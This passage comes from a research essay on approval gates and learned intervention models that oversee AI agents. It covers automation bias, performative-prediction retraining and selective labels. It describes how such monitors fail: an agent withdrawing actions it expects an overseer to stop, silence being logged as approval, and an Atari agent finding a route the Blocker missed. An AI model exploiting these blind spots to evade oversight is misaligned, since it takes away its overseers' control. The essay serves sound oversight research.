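The condition with both messages is the most like a permission request, because an agent that proposes a command also implies that the command is a good idea. Accuracy in that condition, calculated from the published averages, was about 59%, hardly better than with no message. A request might therefore work better if it explained the reason for the gate's uncertainty and left out the agent's case for going ahead. But Bondi and colleagues warn that their results probably won't hold for every task or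 level of expertise.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to take that warning seriously. In the study, 259 doctors and other clinicians received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment. An AI system offered a prediction for each cause. For one group, it withheld its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

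| Decisions where the AI was wrong or withheld its prediction | Correct | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions removed the unneeded treatments they had caused, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken "defers" to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though each had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean that. Causes whose predictions were shown may also have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, though the researchers did not test that difference. Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could account for part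 of the rise.

The two studies made different comparisons, so their results don't contradict each other. Bondi and colleagues compared people who knew that the AI had deferred with people who saw the same photographs and didn't know. Jabbour and colleagues compared deferral with having no AI, and their clinicians saw confident predictions beside the missing ones. An overseer is in a similar position to those clinicians when an agent flags one risk in a command and stays silent about the others, or asks about one command after running fifty without comment. The overseer may take the silence as a sign that the rest is safe. Neither study followed people long enough to show whether experience corrects this.

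### A test with planted faults

To find out where the saved attention goes, researchers could randomly assign developers to three groups for six months. In the first, the agent requests approval for every action. In the second, a gate sends about a tenth of actions for approval. In the third, the agent requests approval for about a tenth of actions, chosen at random, so those actions are no more likely than others to contain a fault. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of good selection from the effect of asking less often.

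The researchers would then plant known faults in the agents' work, as Evans and colleagues planted cancers. In the second and third groups, they would randomly choose which developers see each fault as a request and which see it as an action already under way. If the gate's output determined this instead, the requests would contain the faults the gate detects most easily, and people might detect those most easily too. The planted commands would never run. A developer would catch a fault by refusing the request or, if there was no request, by interrupting the action or reporting it within, say, a day.

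The planted faults must be rare because they change the detection rate they are meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added 50 displays with a known target to a longer search task and found that people then caught more of the real targets. Only detection of targets resembling the planted ones improved, and it did so even without feedback. In one experiment, detection of the target planted most often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%.

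Airports already project false images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to train and monitor screeners, so an employer might welcome this side effect. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image. In an experiment, the side effect would hide the decline researchers were looking for. One fault per developer per month, varied in kind, would add little to the hundreds or thousands of actions an agent takes.

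That rate would still be enough to compare the first three months with the last three. By a standard calculation, distinguishing 70% detection from 88%, the gap that Evans and colleagues found, requires about 80 faults in each set being compared, and somewhat more because each developer contributes several. With 60 developers in each group, the second and third groups would each have about 180 planted faults among requests and 180 among unrequested actions.

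Researchers could then distinguish between the possibilities by comparing the detection rate for requests with the first group's rate, and the detection rate for unrequested actions with the rate from the early months.

| Where the saved attention goes | Faults caught among requests | Faults caught among unrequested actions |
|---|---|---|
| To the remaining requests | More than in the first group | Steady or falling |
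| To watching the agent between requests | About the same | Steady or rising |
| To other work | About the same | Low from the start, or falling |
| Anywhere, while the overseer's skill fades | Falling over the months | Falling over the months |

Researchers would also need to count the harmless actions that each group stopped, since an overseer who refuses everything catches every fault.

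## Whether retraining on changed behaviour settles, and where

Suppose a developer retrains an intervention model every month. Each new model changes the overseer's behaviour, so the data that trained it soon go out of date. The cycle could continue forever, or the changes could shrink until retraining no longer alters the model.

Perdomo and colleagues worked out conditions under which the changes shrink with each retraining. Their theory covers any performative prediction, meaning one that influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. The theory applies to overseers only as far as they meet its assumptions.

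### Stable models and optimal models

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the distribution of data that results when people use the model with those parameters. For an intervention model, each data point $z$ would hold the features of an action and whether the overseer intervened. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on that data point, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

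$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A performatively optimal model is one with the lowest performative risk. Ordinary retraining does something else, which Perdomo and colleagues call *repeated risk minimisation*. The developer collects data while the current model is in use and finds the model that fits those data best:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

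A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the behaviour it produced returns the same model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is easy to check, because the developer only has to retrain once and see whether anything changes. Optimality is much harder to check, because the developer would have to know how people would behave under every other model. In the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict a stable model even though a better one may exist.

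Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Before each toss, the model sees a feature $X$, which is either 1 or −1, and predicts that the chance of heads is $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The true chance is

$$\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$$

where $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon$ is the influence of the prediction. Let both be 0.2. A developer who fits the model before anyone uses it gets $\theta = 0.2$, which predicts heads 70% of the time when $X = 1$. Using that model raises the true chance to 74%. Retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$. If the loss is the squared error, the optimal value is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or about 0.33.

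| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted chance of heads when $X=1$ | True chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the lowest loss even though its predictions are less accurate than the stable model's. It exaggerates the coin's bias, which makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the loss this way *steering*, as opposed to learning. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one would raise the loss by 0.007 if the coin stayed as it was, but the change in the coin lowers it by 0.011.

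Performative optimality is a dubious goal for an intervention model because an overseer who approves everything is perfectly predictable, so a model could reduce its loss by encouraging people to approve everything. Performative stability at least rewards a model for describing the overseer correctly.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under three assumptions:

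- The loss is smooth, which means that a small change in the parameters or the data changes its slope only a little. A number $\beta$ limits how fast the slope can change.
- The loss is strongly convex. Plotted against the parameters, it forms a bowl whose curvature is at least $\gamma$ everywhere, so each set of data has a single best model.
- People's response has limited sensitivity. If two models differ by a distance $r$, the data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon r$. The distance between two sets of data is the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability around.

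If $\varepsilon$ is below $\gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and after $t$ rounds

$$\|\theta_t - \theta_{\text{PS}}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{t} \|\theta_0 - \theta_{\text{PS}}\|$$

where $\theta_{\text{PS}}$ is the stable model. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is 0.5, each round at least halves the remaining distance, and ten rounds reduce it to less than a thousandth. The convexity of the loss draws successive models together while people's response drives them apart, and the condition on $\varepsilon$ ensures that the first effect is stronger.

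A second theorem limits how far the stable model can be from an optimal one, $\theta_{\text{PO}}$. If the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most $L_z$ for each unit of change in the data, then

$$\|\theta_{\text{PO}} - \theta_{\text{PS}}\| \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

When people respond only weakly to the model, retraining produces a model that predicts their behaviour nearly as well as possible.

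Retraining can fail if any of the assumptions is false. With squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 1. Suppose a model predicts a single number $\theta$ and the outcome is always $1 + \varepsilon\theta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, retraining from zero gives predictions of 1, 1.5 and 1.75, which approach 2. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$, the predictions are 1, 2.5, 4.75 and about 8.1, and they grow without limit.

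In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. With repeated retraining, the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. An agent could produce this pattern by dropping any action it expects the overseer to stop. The model forecasts a stop, the agent drops the action, and the overseer has nothing to stop. The retrained model then forecasts no stop, the agent proposes the action again, and the overseer stops it.

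That example has no stable forecast because the response jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the general point to work in the 1950s by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon, who asked whether a public forecast can come true. Let $R(f)$ be the rate of interventions that follows a forecast $f$, with both between 0 and 1. Then $R(f) - f$ cannot be negative at $f = 0$ or positive at $f = 1$. If $R$ has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some $f$, and that forecast comes true. However, retraining may not find it.

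### Which assumptions an overseer meets

The developer chooses the loss, so they control whether the first two assumptions hold. Hedwig's gate, for example, is a logistic regression, and a penalty on large parameters would make its loss strongly convex. Perdomo and colleagues added such a penalty in their simulation.

The assumption about sensitivity is more doubtful because gates use cut-offs. If retraining moves an action's score in Hedwig from 0.19 to 0.21, past the cut-off for asking, the overseer no longer gets a request. Across thousands of actions with widely spread scores, the total effect may be smooth, but it will jump if many similar actions score close to the cut-off. This is likely when an agent runs the same few commands all day.

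The basic theorem also assumes unlimited data. Perdomo and colleagues give a version for finite samples, but it requires $\varepsilon$ to be below half the previous limit, and the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the number of features. That is the worst case, and developers can often manage with far less data. But interventions are scarce, so a model that changes from month to month may just be fitting noise.

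The least realistic assumption is that people have no memory. The distribution map gives the same data whenever the developer uses the same model, whatever came before. An overseer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands is unlikely to respond like one who has just started. Anthropic's testers, for example, stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, allow people's behaviour to depend on both the current model and their previous behaviour. If $\varepsilon$ limits the sensitivity to each, retraining converges when

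$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1$$

With squared error, $\varepsilon$ must now be below 0.5 instead of 1. To show that the stricter limit is necessary, Brown and colleagues use an outcome equal to 1, plus $\varepsilon$ times the previous outcome, plus $\varepsilon$ times the prediction. After retraining, the prediction equals the previous outcome, so the previous outcome counts twice. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the predictions grow without bound, whereas without memory they would settle at 2.5. Memory can also change where the predictions settle. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, they reach 5 instead of 1.67.

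Brown and colleagues also analyse a method in which the developer retrains only after people's behaviour has settled under the current model. This method converges too, but the guarantee involves more rounds of use. In their simulation, one group of loan applicants responded to the current model, another to the previous one and a third to the one before that. When applicants' responses were weak or moderate, waiting for all three groups to catch up required fewer retrainings but took longer overall. Hedwig retrains after every decision, so a developer's habits never have time to settle under one version. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify in practice that people respond in a fixed way, or how sensitive they are.

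### Neural networks and older data

Strong convexity also fails for neural networks, including the fine-tuned language models that Guo and colleagues used to predict interventions, because the loss has many separate minima as the parameters vary. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by assuming that people respond to the model's predictions and not directly to its parameters. This is more realistic, since an overseer never sees the parameters. The loss then only has to be strongly convex in the prediction, and squared error meets that condition.

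In exchange, Mofakhami and colleagues need a stricter limit on how people respond. In particular, any data that can occur under one model must be possible under every other. If the network can't represent every blend of two functions it can learn, they guarantee only that retraining gets close to a stable model, and it gets closer with networks that can better approximate the right predictions. They leave for future work the case where people respond to a decision based on the prediction. A request is such a decision, so the case that matters most for gates remains open.

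Developers can make retraining more likely to settle by reusing older data. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), the model trains on an average of the last two rounds instead of only the latest. For a comparable class of problems, this raises the limit on feedback strength from 1 to about 1.155. In a simulation of credit scoring, using two rounds nearly halved the early shifts in loss that each new model caused, and adding more rounds helped progressively less. For a developer who already stores old logs, this is an easy way to protect against a model that swings back and forth. But the stable models are the same as with ordinary retraining, so reusing old data doesn't improve them.

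The experiments behind these results provide little evidence about how real people respond. Perdomo, Brown, Mofakhami, Khorsandi and their colleagues all used the same set of loan records, with simulated applicants who changed their details according to a formula. That is a fair test of the mathematics, but none of the experiments observed a real person, let alone an overseer, responding to a retrained model.

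### Where a forecast of interventions settles

Retraining may converge without producing a useful forecast. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies where retraining settles in a simple case, in which the outcome combines a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model with a part proportional to the prediction. On a video platform, the stable signal might be a video's quality. The platform displays a video more prominently if it predicts that people will watch it, and this prominence adds to the watch time. Hardt proves that retraining, with suitable adjustments, can end up ranking videos by quality even if the platform affects watch time much more than quality does.

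Hardt doesn't discuss overseers, so applying his model to them is an extrapolation, and the numbers below are invented. Suppose that every action goes to the overseer, with a warning that becomes more prominent as the forecast rises. For actions of kind $x$, let $f(x)$ be the forecast rate of interventions, $s(x)$ the rate at which the overseer would intervene regardless of the forecast, and $b(x)$ the strength of the feedback. The actual rate is $s(x) + b(x)f(x)$. A model trained with squared error learns the average outcome for each kind of action, so the next forecast is

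$$f_{t+1}(x) = s(x) + b(x)f_t(x)$$

The forecast stops changing when it equals

$$f(x) = \frac{s(x)}{1 - b(x)}$$

Each retraining multiplies the distance from this value by $b$, so the forecast settles if $b$ is between −1 and 1.

| Kind of action | $s$ | $b$ | First four forecasts after zero | Stable forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous faults | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.525, 0.563 | 0.60 |
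| Subtle faults | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Harmless actions that look alarming | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.10, 0.18, 0.244, 0.295 | 0.50 |
| Conspicuous faults that the agent sometimes withdraws | 0.30 | −0.5 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.225, 0.188 | 0.20 |

A busy overseer stops 30% of conspicuous faults without help. The first retrained model forecasts this rate, and the warning makes the overseer look more closely. The rate then rises until both the forecast and the actual rate are 60%. For subtle faults, the forecast stays at 5% because the overseer looks again after a warning and still sees nothing wrong.

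Both forecasts are now stable and exactly right, but a stable, accurate forecast of interventions can still be a poor forecast of faults. Every action in the first two rows is faulty, so a forecast of faults would be 100% for both. The forecast of interventions is instead 12 times as high for conspicuous faults as for subtle ones. The overseer's unaided rates differ by a factor of six, so the feedback has doubled the gap. In Hardt's example, the stable signal is quality, which is presumably what the platform's users want. Here it is whatever the overseer notices unprompted, and retraining will not add the faults that the overseer never notices.

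Hardt argues that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives but not the absolute numbers. The ranking would be enough for many gates, which could send the actions with the highest forecasts. But it is only safe if the feedback is equally strong for every kind of action. In the table, the overseer without help stops only 10% of the harmless actions that look alarming, but warnings about them are very persuasive, so their forecast rises to 50%. If warnings had no effect on conspicuous faults, the forecast for those faults would stay at 30%, and the harmless actions would rank above them.

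### When the forecast prevents the intervention

Feedback can also be negative. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two medical examples. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes death more likely. If a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, staff may arrange extra care that prevents the return.

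The last row of the table shows the second pattern. The agent withdraws some of the actions it expects the overseer to stop, and the log records each of these as having no intervention. A high forecast leads to more withdrawals and fewer stops, so the next forecast is too low, and the one after that is too high. The swings shrink, and the forecast settles at 20%. If $b$ were −1, the forecast would keep alternating between 30% and zero.

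The fall from 30% to 20% may have happened because the agent replaced the withdrawn actions with safer ones, or with equally harmful ones that the overseer is less likely to recognise. The forecast would be equally accurate in both cases.

If feedback is too strong for ordinary retraining to settle, Hardt recommends a penalty on large predictions. With a penalty of strength $\delta$, the next forecast becomes

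$$f_{t+1}(x) = \frac{s(x) + b(x)f_t(x)}{1 + \delta}$$

and the forecast settles if $b$ is between $-(1+\delta)$ and $1+\delta$. With $s = 0.3$, $b = -1$ and $\delta = 1$, it settles at 10%. But the overseer then intervenes in 20% of cases, so the penalty has made the forecast steady by making it too low. A gate that used it would ask too seldom. Hardt shows that a developer who knows $b$ can correct for this. Multiplying the forecast by $(1+\delta-b)/(1-b)$, which is 1.5 here, gives 15%, the forecast that would come true.

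### Whether a low forecast warns or reassures

These examples assume that a forecast of zero has no effect on the overseer and that, when $b$ is positive, any higher forecast makes them more likely to step in. But a forecast of 30% might reasonably reassure an overseer and make them less likely to step in.

Another version of Hardt's model can represent this. It replaces each rate with its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a stop to the chance of no stop, and keeps the same formula for retraining. It also suits gates like Hedwig's, since logistic regression works with log-odds. A forecast of 50% has no effect, a higher one makes the overseer more likely to intervene, and a lower one makes them less likely to.

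Suppose that $b$ is 0.5 and that the overseer, given a neutral forecast, stops 30% of conspicuous faults and 5% of subtle ones. Retraining now lowers both rates, which settle at about 16% for conspicuous faults and about 0.3% for subtle ones. In the earlier version, positive feedback of the same nominal strength raised the rate for conspicuous faults to 60%.

So the direction of the effect depends on how people read the forecast. Designers can partly control this by phrasing a warning as a reason for caution or by leaving out the number. Neither Bondi and colleagues nor Jabbour and colleagues retrained the AI on people's responses to its deferrals, so neither study measured this kind of feedback.

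### How a cut-off can preserve a mistake

So far, every action has reached the overseer, but a gate sends only some of them. Hardt's results hold however the mix of actions changes between rounds, as long as every kind of action keeps appearing in the data. A gate that stops sending one kind of action violates this condition, because the overseer no longer labels actions of that kind.

Suppose the gate sends the overseer only actions with a forecast intervention chance of at least 10%. Subtle faults have a forecast of 5%, so the overseer no longer sees them. If the developer leaves unsent actions out of the training data, the model learns nothing more about subtle faults. If the developer records unsent actions as "no intervention", the forecast for subtle faults drops to zero. Either way, the overseer can't correct the forecast, even if they later learn to recognise these faults.

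The same thing can happen to conspicuous faults by bad luck. An overseer who stops 30% of them has about a 17% chance of stopping none of the first five. A model trained on those five would forecast zero, and the gate would never refer such an action to the overseer again. With better luck in the first sample, the forecast would rise to 60%. This kind of action has two stable forecasts, and the first few cases determine which one the model reaches. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees a single stable model, doesn't apply because the response jumps at the cut-off.

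In the extreme case, a gate never sends an action to the overseer for approval, and the developer counts every action as accepted. If the overseer has no other way to intervene, a forecast of zero probability of intervention is always right. The model then has zero loss, so it is both performatively stable and performatively optimal, even though the overseer reviews nothing.

### Estimating the feedback from two retrainings

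A developer who knew $b$ could tell whether retraining will settle and how much of the forecast is the model's own doing. In Hardt's model, two retrainings are enough to calculate it. Subtracting one round's formula from the next gives

$$b(x) = \frac{f_{t+2}(x) - f_{t+1}(x)}{f_{t+1}(x) - f_t(x)}$$

For conspicuous faults, the first three forecasts are 0, 0.30 and 0.45. The forecast rises by 0.30 and then by 0.15, so $b$ is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. The overseer's unaided rate is $f_{t+1} - b f_t$, which is 0.30, and the stable forecast is 0.60. The developer can skip the intermediate rounds and use that forecast. The method works even if retraining would never settle by itself.

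The formula fails if the forecast doesn't move, because it then divides zero by zero. A developer who inherits a model that has already settled can't tell whether strong feedback or the overseer's own judgement keeps its forecast steady. To find out, they would have to change the forecast deliberately and watch what happens. The same is true of actions that the gate never sends.

The method also fails if anything else changes between rounds. Suppose there is no feedback, but an accident at another company makes the overseer more cautious, and the overseer's unaided rate rises from 30% to 40%. The forecasts are 0, 0.30 and 0.40, and the formula gives a $b$ of 0.33. The developer would blame the model for a change it didn't cause. Overseers and agents change all the time, so this is probably the most serious weakness in practice. Hardt shows that once the stable signal or the feedback can drift,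 successive forecasts no longer identify $b$ without further assumptions.

Noise also makes the stable forecast uncertain. If the overseer reviews 200 conspicuous faults in each round, the 95% interval for the estimate of $b$ runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. With $s$ at 0.3, the lower end gives a stable forecast of 38%, and the upper end gives 150%, which is impossible.

### Estimating it with random assignment

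Random assignment deals with drift better. A developer could run the old and new models side by side and randomly assign each session to one of them. Suppose the old model forecasts a 30% chance that overseers will stop a conspicuous fault, and the new one forecasts 45%. If overseers stop 45% of these faults in the old model's sessions and 52.5% in the new model's, the stopping rates differ by 7.5 percentage points and the forecasts by 15, so $b$ is 0.5. An accident in the news would affect both groups equally, so its effect would largely cancel out.

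Two successive models may differ too little to estimate $b$ precisely. If one group instead saw warnings based on a forecast of 20% and the other on a forecast of 60%, the developer would need about 1,150 faults of this kind in each group to estimate $b$ to within 0.1. Few developers will have that many real faults, and deliberately misleading overseers about real actions could let some faults through. Planted faults that never run would be safer.

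Random requests solve a different problem, that of missing labels. If the gate sends the overseer a small random share of the actions it would normally let through, the overseer labels some actions of every kind, and retraining can correct a mistaken forecast of zero. In the earlier example, if the gate sent one in 20 of the conspicuous faults it would otherwise let through, the overseer would first stop one after about 67 such faults on average. To estimate feedback as well, the developer has to vary the forecast or the warning that accompanies a request.

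The closest existing experiment is in *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026). While agents did standard test tasks, such as handling a shop's customer orders, the researchers used a coin flip at each eligible step to decide whether the agent's proposed action was reviewed or ran directly. They could then compare the outcomes of similar actions with and without review. In the shop tasks, review made success more likely for several types of order handling. In other tests, the effect varied with the agent and the skill involved.

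Sawarni and colleagues measured how review affected task success, which is closer to what a developer cares about than the number of interventions. They also separated the effect of one review when later reviews remain random from its effect when no later reviews follow. This distinction matters because an early review can change everything the agent does afterwards. But their method needs every relevant action to have some chance of being reviewed and some chance of running without review, and a developer may be unwilling to let a command that could destroy a database run unreviewed. Long tasks are also difficult to study this way. If a task has ten decision points, each with an even chance of review, only about one session in 1,000 would have no reviews, so estimates of what happens without any oversight rely heavily on statistical modelling.

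The method also assumes that what happens in one session doesn't affect another. That is reasonable for separate runs of an agent on a test, but not for an overseer who handles many sessions and carries fatigue, habits and suspicions from one to the next. If a new gate makes someone less attentive in general, they will also review the old gate's requests less carefully, and a comparison between sessions will miss the effect. To measure it, developers would have to randomly assign each overseer, rather than each session, to a gate and keep them there long enough for their habits to change.

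## Whether the model learns what is wrong or only what overseers notice

An intervention model learns from what overseers do, so even a stable and accurate one can let most faults through. How serious this is depends on why the overseer didn't stop them. The gate may never have sent the overseer a request about the fault. The overseer may have approved the request without reading it. Or they may have read it carefully and seen nothing wrong, which is called a *blind spot* if it happens regularly with one kind of fault.

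The log shows no intervention in any of these cases. Suppose that the gate sends a fault to the overseer with probability $g$, that the overseer pays attention with probability $a$, and that an attentive overseer recognises the fault with probability $v$. If the overseer acts only on requests, then

$$P(\text{stop} \mid \text{fault}) = g\,a\,v$$

If overseers stop half of all faults, the gate may be sending them only half of the faults, they may be reading only half of the requests, or they may be recognising only half of the faults they read about. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

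| Why nobody stopped the fault | How to find out | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The gate never asked | Record which actions the gate sent | Random checks of unsent actions |
| The overseer wasn't paying attention | Show the same person the action again when they are rested | Fewer requests, or a model that averages over many decisions |
| The overseer looked and couldn't see the fault | The rested person approves it again, but it turns out badly | Labels from some other source, such as outcomes |

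A second look doesn't always show why something was missed. Evans and colleagues' radiologists missed 15 planted cancers in the clinic. Every reader found seven of these in the laboratory, so those seven were evidently visible. The other eight may have been blind spots or just difficult.

### Labels for only some of the actions

When the gate decides which actions get a verdict, the labels are selective. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising this problem for machine learning in 2017. Their main example, retold in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), was bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have skipped the court date or committed another crime. Medical researchers have long called a similar problem verification bias, which arises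 when only some patients get the test that settles whether they have a disease.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the difference in symbols. A developer wants $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, which for an agent would be the chance that an action with features $X$ is faulty. The data only give $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$, the chance of a fault among actions that an earlier decision $D$ selected for review. Methods for correcting this kind of bias usually assume that every case had some chance of being labeled, which isn't true when a fixed cut-off determines which actions are reviewed.

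The resulting error can be as large as the model allows, even if every label is correct and nobody reacts to the model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example about accepting applicants, which carries over to a gate. In the gate version, every action is faulty. A tenth of the actions have the feature $x = 1$ and the rest have $x = -1$. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, which can't be negative, and it estimates the chance of a fault as $\sigma(\theta x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The gate sends an action to the overseer if $\theta x$ is at least zero.

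With labels for every action, the best choice is $\theta = 0$, which gives every action a 50% chance of being faulty. A higher value would improve the forecast for one tenth of the actions but worsen it for the rest. If $\theta$ starts above zero, however, the gate sends only the actions with $x = 1$. The overseer correctly reports that they are all faulty, and raising $\theta$ always fits those labels better, so retraining pushes it to its upper limit. If that limit is 5, the model gives the unsent actions, all of which are also faulty, only a 0.7% chance of being faulty.

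Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious way to retrain. The developer specifies a range, from $l$ to $u$, for the chance that an unlabelled case is positive, and the training penalises the model for something close to the worst value in that range. For a logistic model, one round of this retraining gives parameters that differ from those that full labels would give by at most

$$\frac{R}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-O)(u-l)\big]$$

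where $O$ is 1 for labelled cases and 0 for the rest, $R$ limits the size of the features, and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If a gate sends a tenth of actions and the developer knows nothing about the others, the expected value is 0.9. If the developer knows that at most 5% of any kind of unsent action is faulty, it falls to 0.045. In a simulation of lending, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every label. But the range has to be right, and a developer who takes it from the overseer's own checks will set it too low for faults the overseer can't see.

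### Silence as approval

Many developers make the simpler assumption that an overseer who doesn't step in is content. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues based a learning method on this assumption in *Learning from Interventions*. They assume that a human supervising a robot considers some actions "good enough", lets the robot continue while it sticks to these, and takes over as soon as it doesn't. In their experiments with a small self-driving car, the method labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad and the earlier steps as good enough. It also trained the car to copy what the human did after taking over.

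The assumption worked well there. The car learned to take a sharp right turn without collisions after 311 samples of human driving. With HG-DAgger, which learns from the human's driving but not from the absence of intervention, it needed only 223 samples but drove more jerkily, because it was mostly copying people swerving back from trouble. So the absence of intervention is informative when an expert is watching the whole time and the fault is a car heading for a wall. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a consistent expert and that supervision still requires alertness. In their simulations, a car with an overly passive expert failed to learn.

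An overseer behind a gate is passive by design. In the next round of the thousand-action example, suppose again that the 900 unsent actions contain all 20 faults that ran, 4 conspicuous and 16 inconspicuous. If the developer treats the overseer's silence as approval, all 20 now count as acceptable in the training data.

The four conspicuous faults do more damage if they share a feature that made the gate miss them. If the gate missed them by chance, the 20 stops of similar faults outweigh them, and the next model will still give such actions a high forecast. But if all four, for example, deleted a folder through a Python script instead of a shell command, the log contains four apparent approvals of that method and no stops, so the next gate will be even less likely to send such deletions to the overseer. The log has no stops to outweigh the labels on the 16 inconspicuous faults.

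Checking a random sample of the unsent actions would fix this only if the reviewer could recognise every fault. Suppose the developer has 90 of the 900 reviewed. The sample will contain two faults on average. A perfect judge will find both, and multiplying by ten gives the correct total of 20. The usual overseer recognises only the conspicuous faults and finds 0.4 on average, which gives an estimate of 4.

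| How the developer labels the 900 unsent actions | Faults found, on average | Estimated faults among the 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as approval | 0 | 0 |
| The usual overseer checks 90 at random | 0.4 | 4 |
| A perfect judge checks 90 at random | 2 | 20 |

Random checks fix the problem of selective labels, since the usual overseer's estimate of 4 is correct for the faults they can recognise. But the checks don't reveal the faults in the overseer's blind spot. They may even make the blind spot harder to suspect, because the developer now has a properly sampled estimate, although it is five times too low.

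A single round of checks is also noisy, since the usual overseer will find nothing in about two rounds out of three, and even the perfect judge will find nothing in about one out of eight. The 90 checks nearly double the number of requests, which partly defeats the gate's purpose, although a developer could spread them over several rounds. No judge is perfect, but a specialist who runs a suspicious script on a copy of the data and then counts the records would come much closer than someone who glances at the command.

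### An early attempt to imitate a human blocker

*Trial without Error* provides the best early evidence of what happens when a learned model replaces a human who blocks actions. Two of the researchers watched agents learn three Atari games and blocked every move they considered catastrophic. In Pong, an agent's catastrophe was moving its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting its own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained on their decisions, took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

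In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on new agents, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The catastrophes in these games were easy to recognise, and the overseer could always prevent them at the last moment without any skill at the game.

In Road Runner, a harder case, an early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned that dying at the right moment let it replay the first level, where it could earn more points than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but the agent learned instead to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably failed to recognise this because the scene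 looked too different from its training examples.

The researchers then searched the 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight. These mistakes were lapses rather than blind spots, because the researchers recognised them on a second look. They found some of them by looking for frames where the Blocker disagreed with the human label. This method works for occasional slips, because the Blocker has learned from many similar frames with correct labels, but it would miss a mistake that the overseer makes every time, because the Blocker would have learned to make it too.

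The game also counted deaths independently of the Blocker's outputs and the humans' judgments. A developer who only tested whether the Blocker agreed with the human on held-out frames might have missed the problem, because those frames came from the same early period of play and contained the same kinds of mistakes.

Labelling was the other limit. The researchers estimate the human time needed as

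$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

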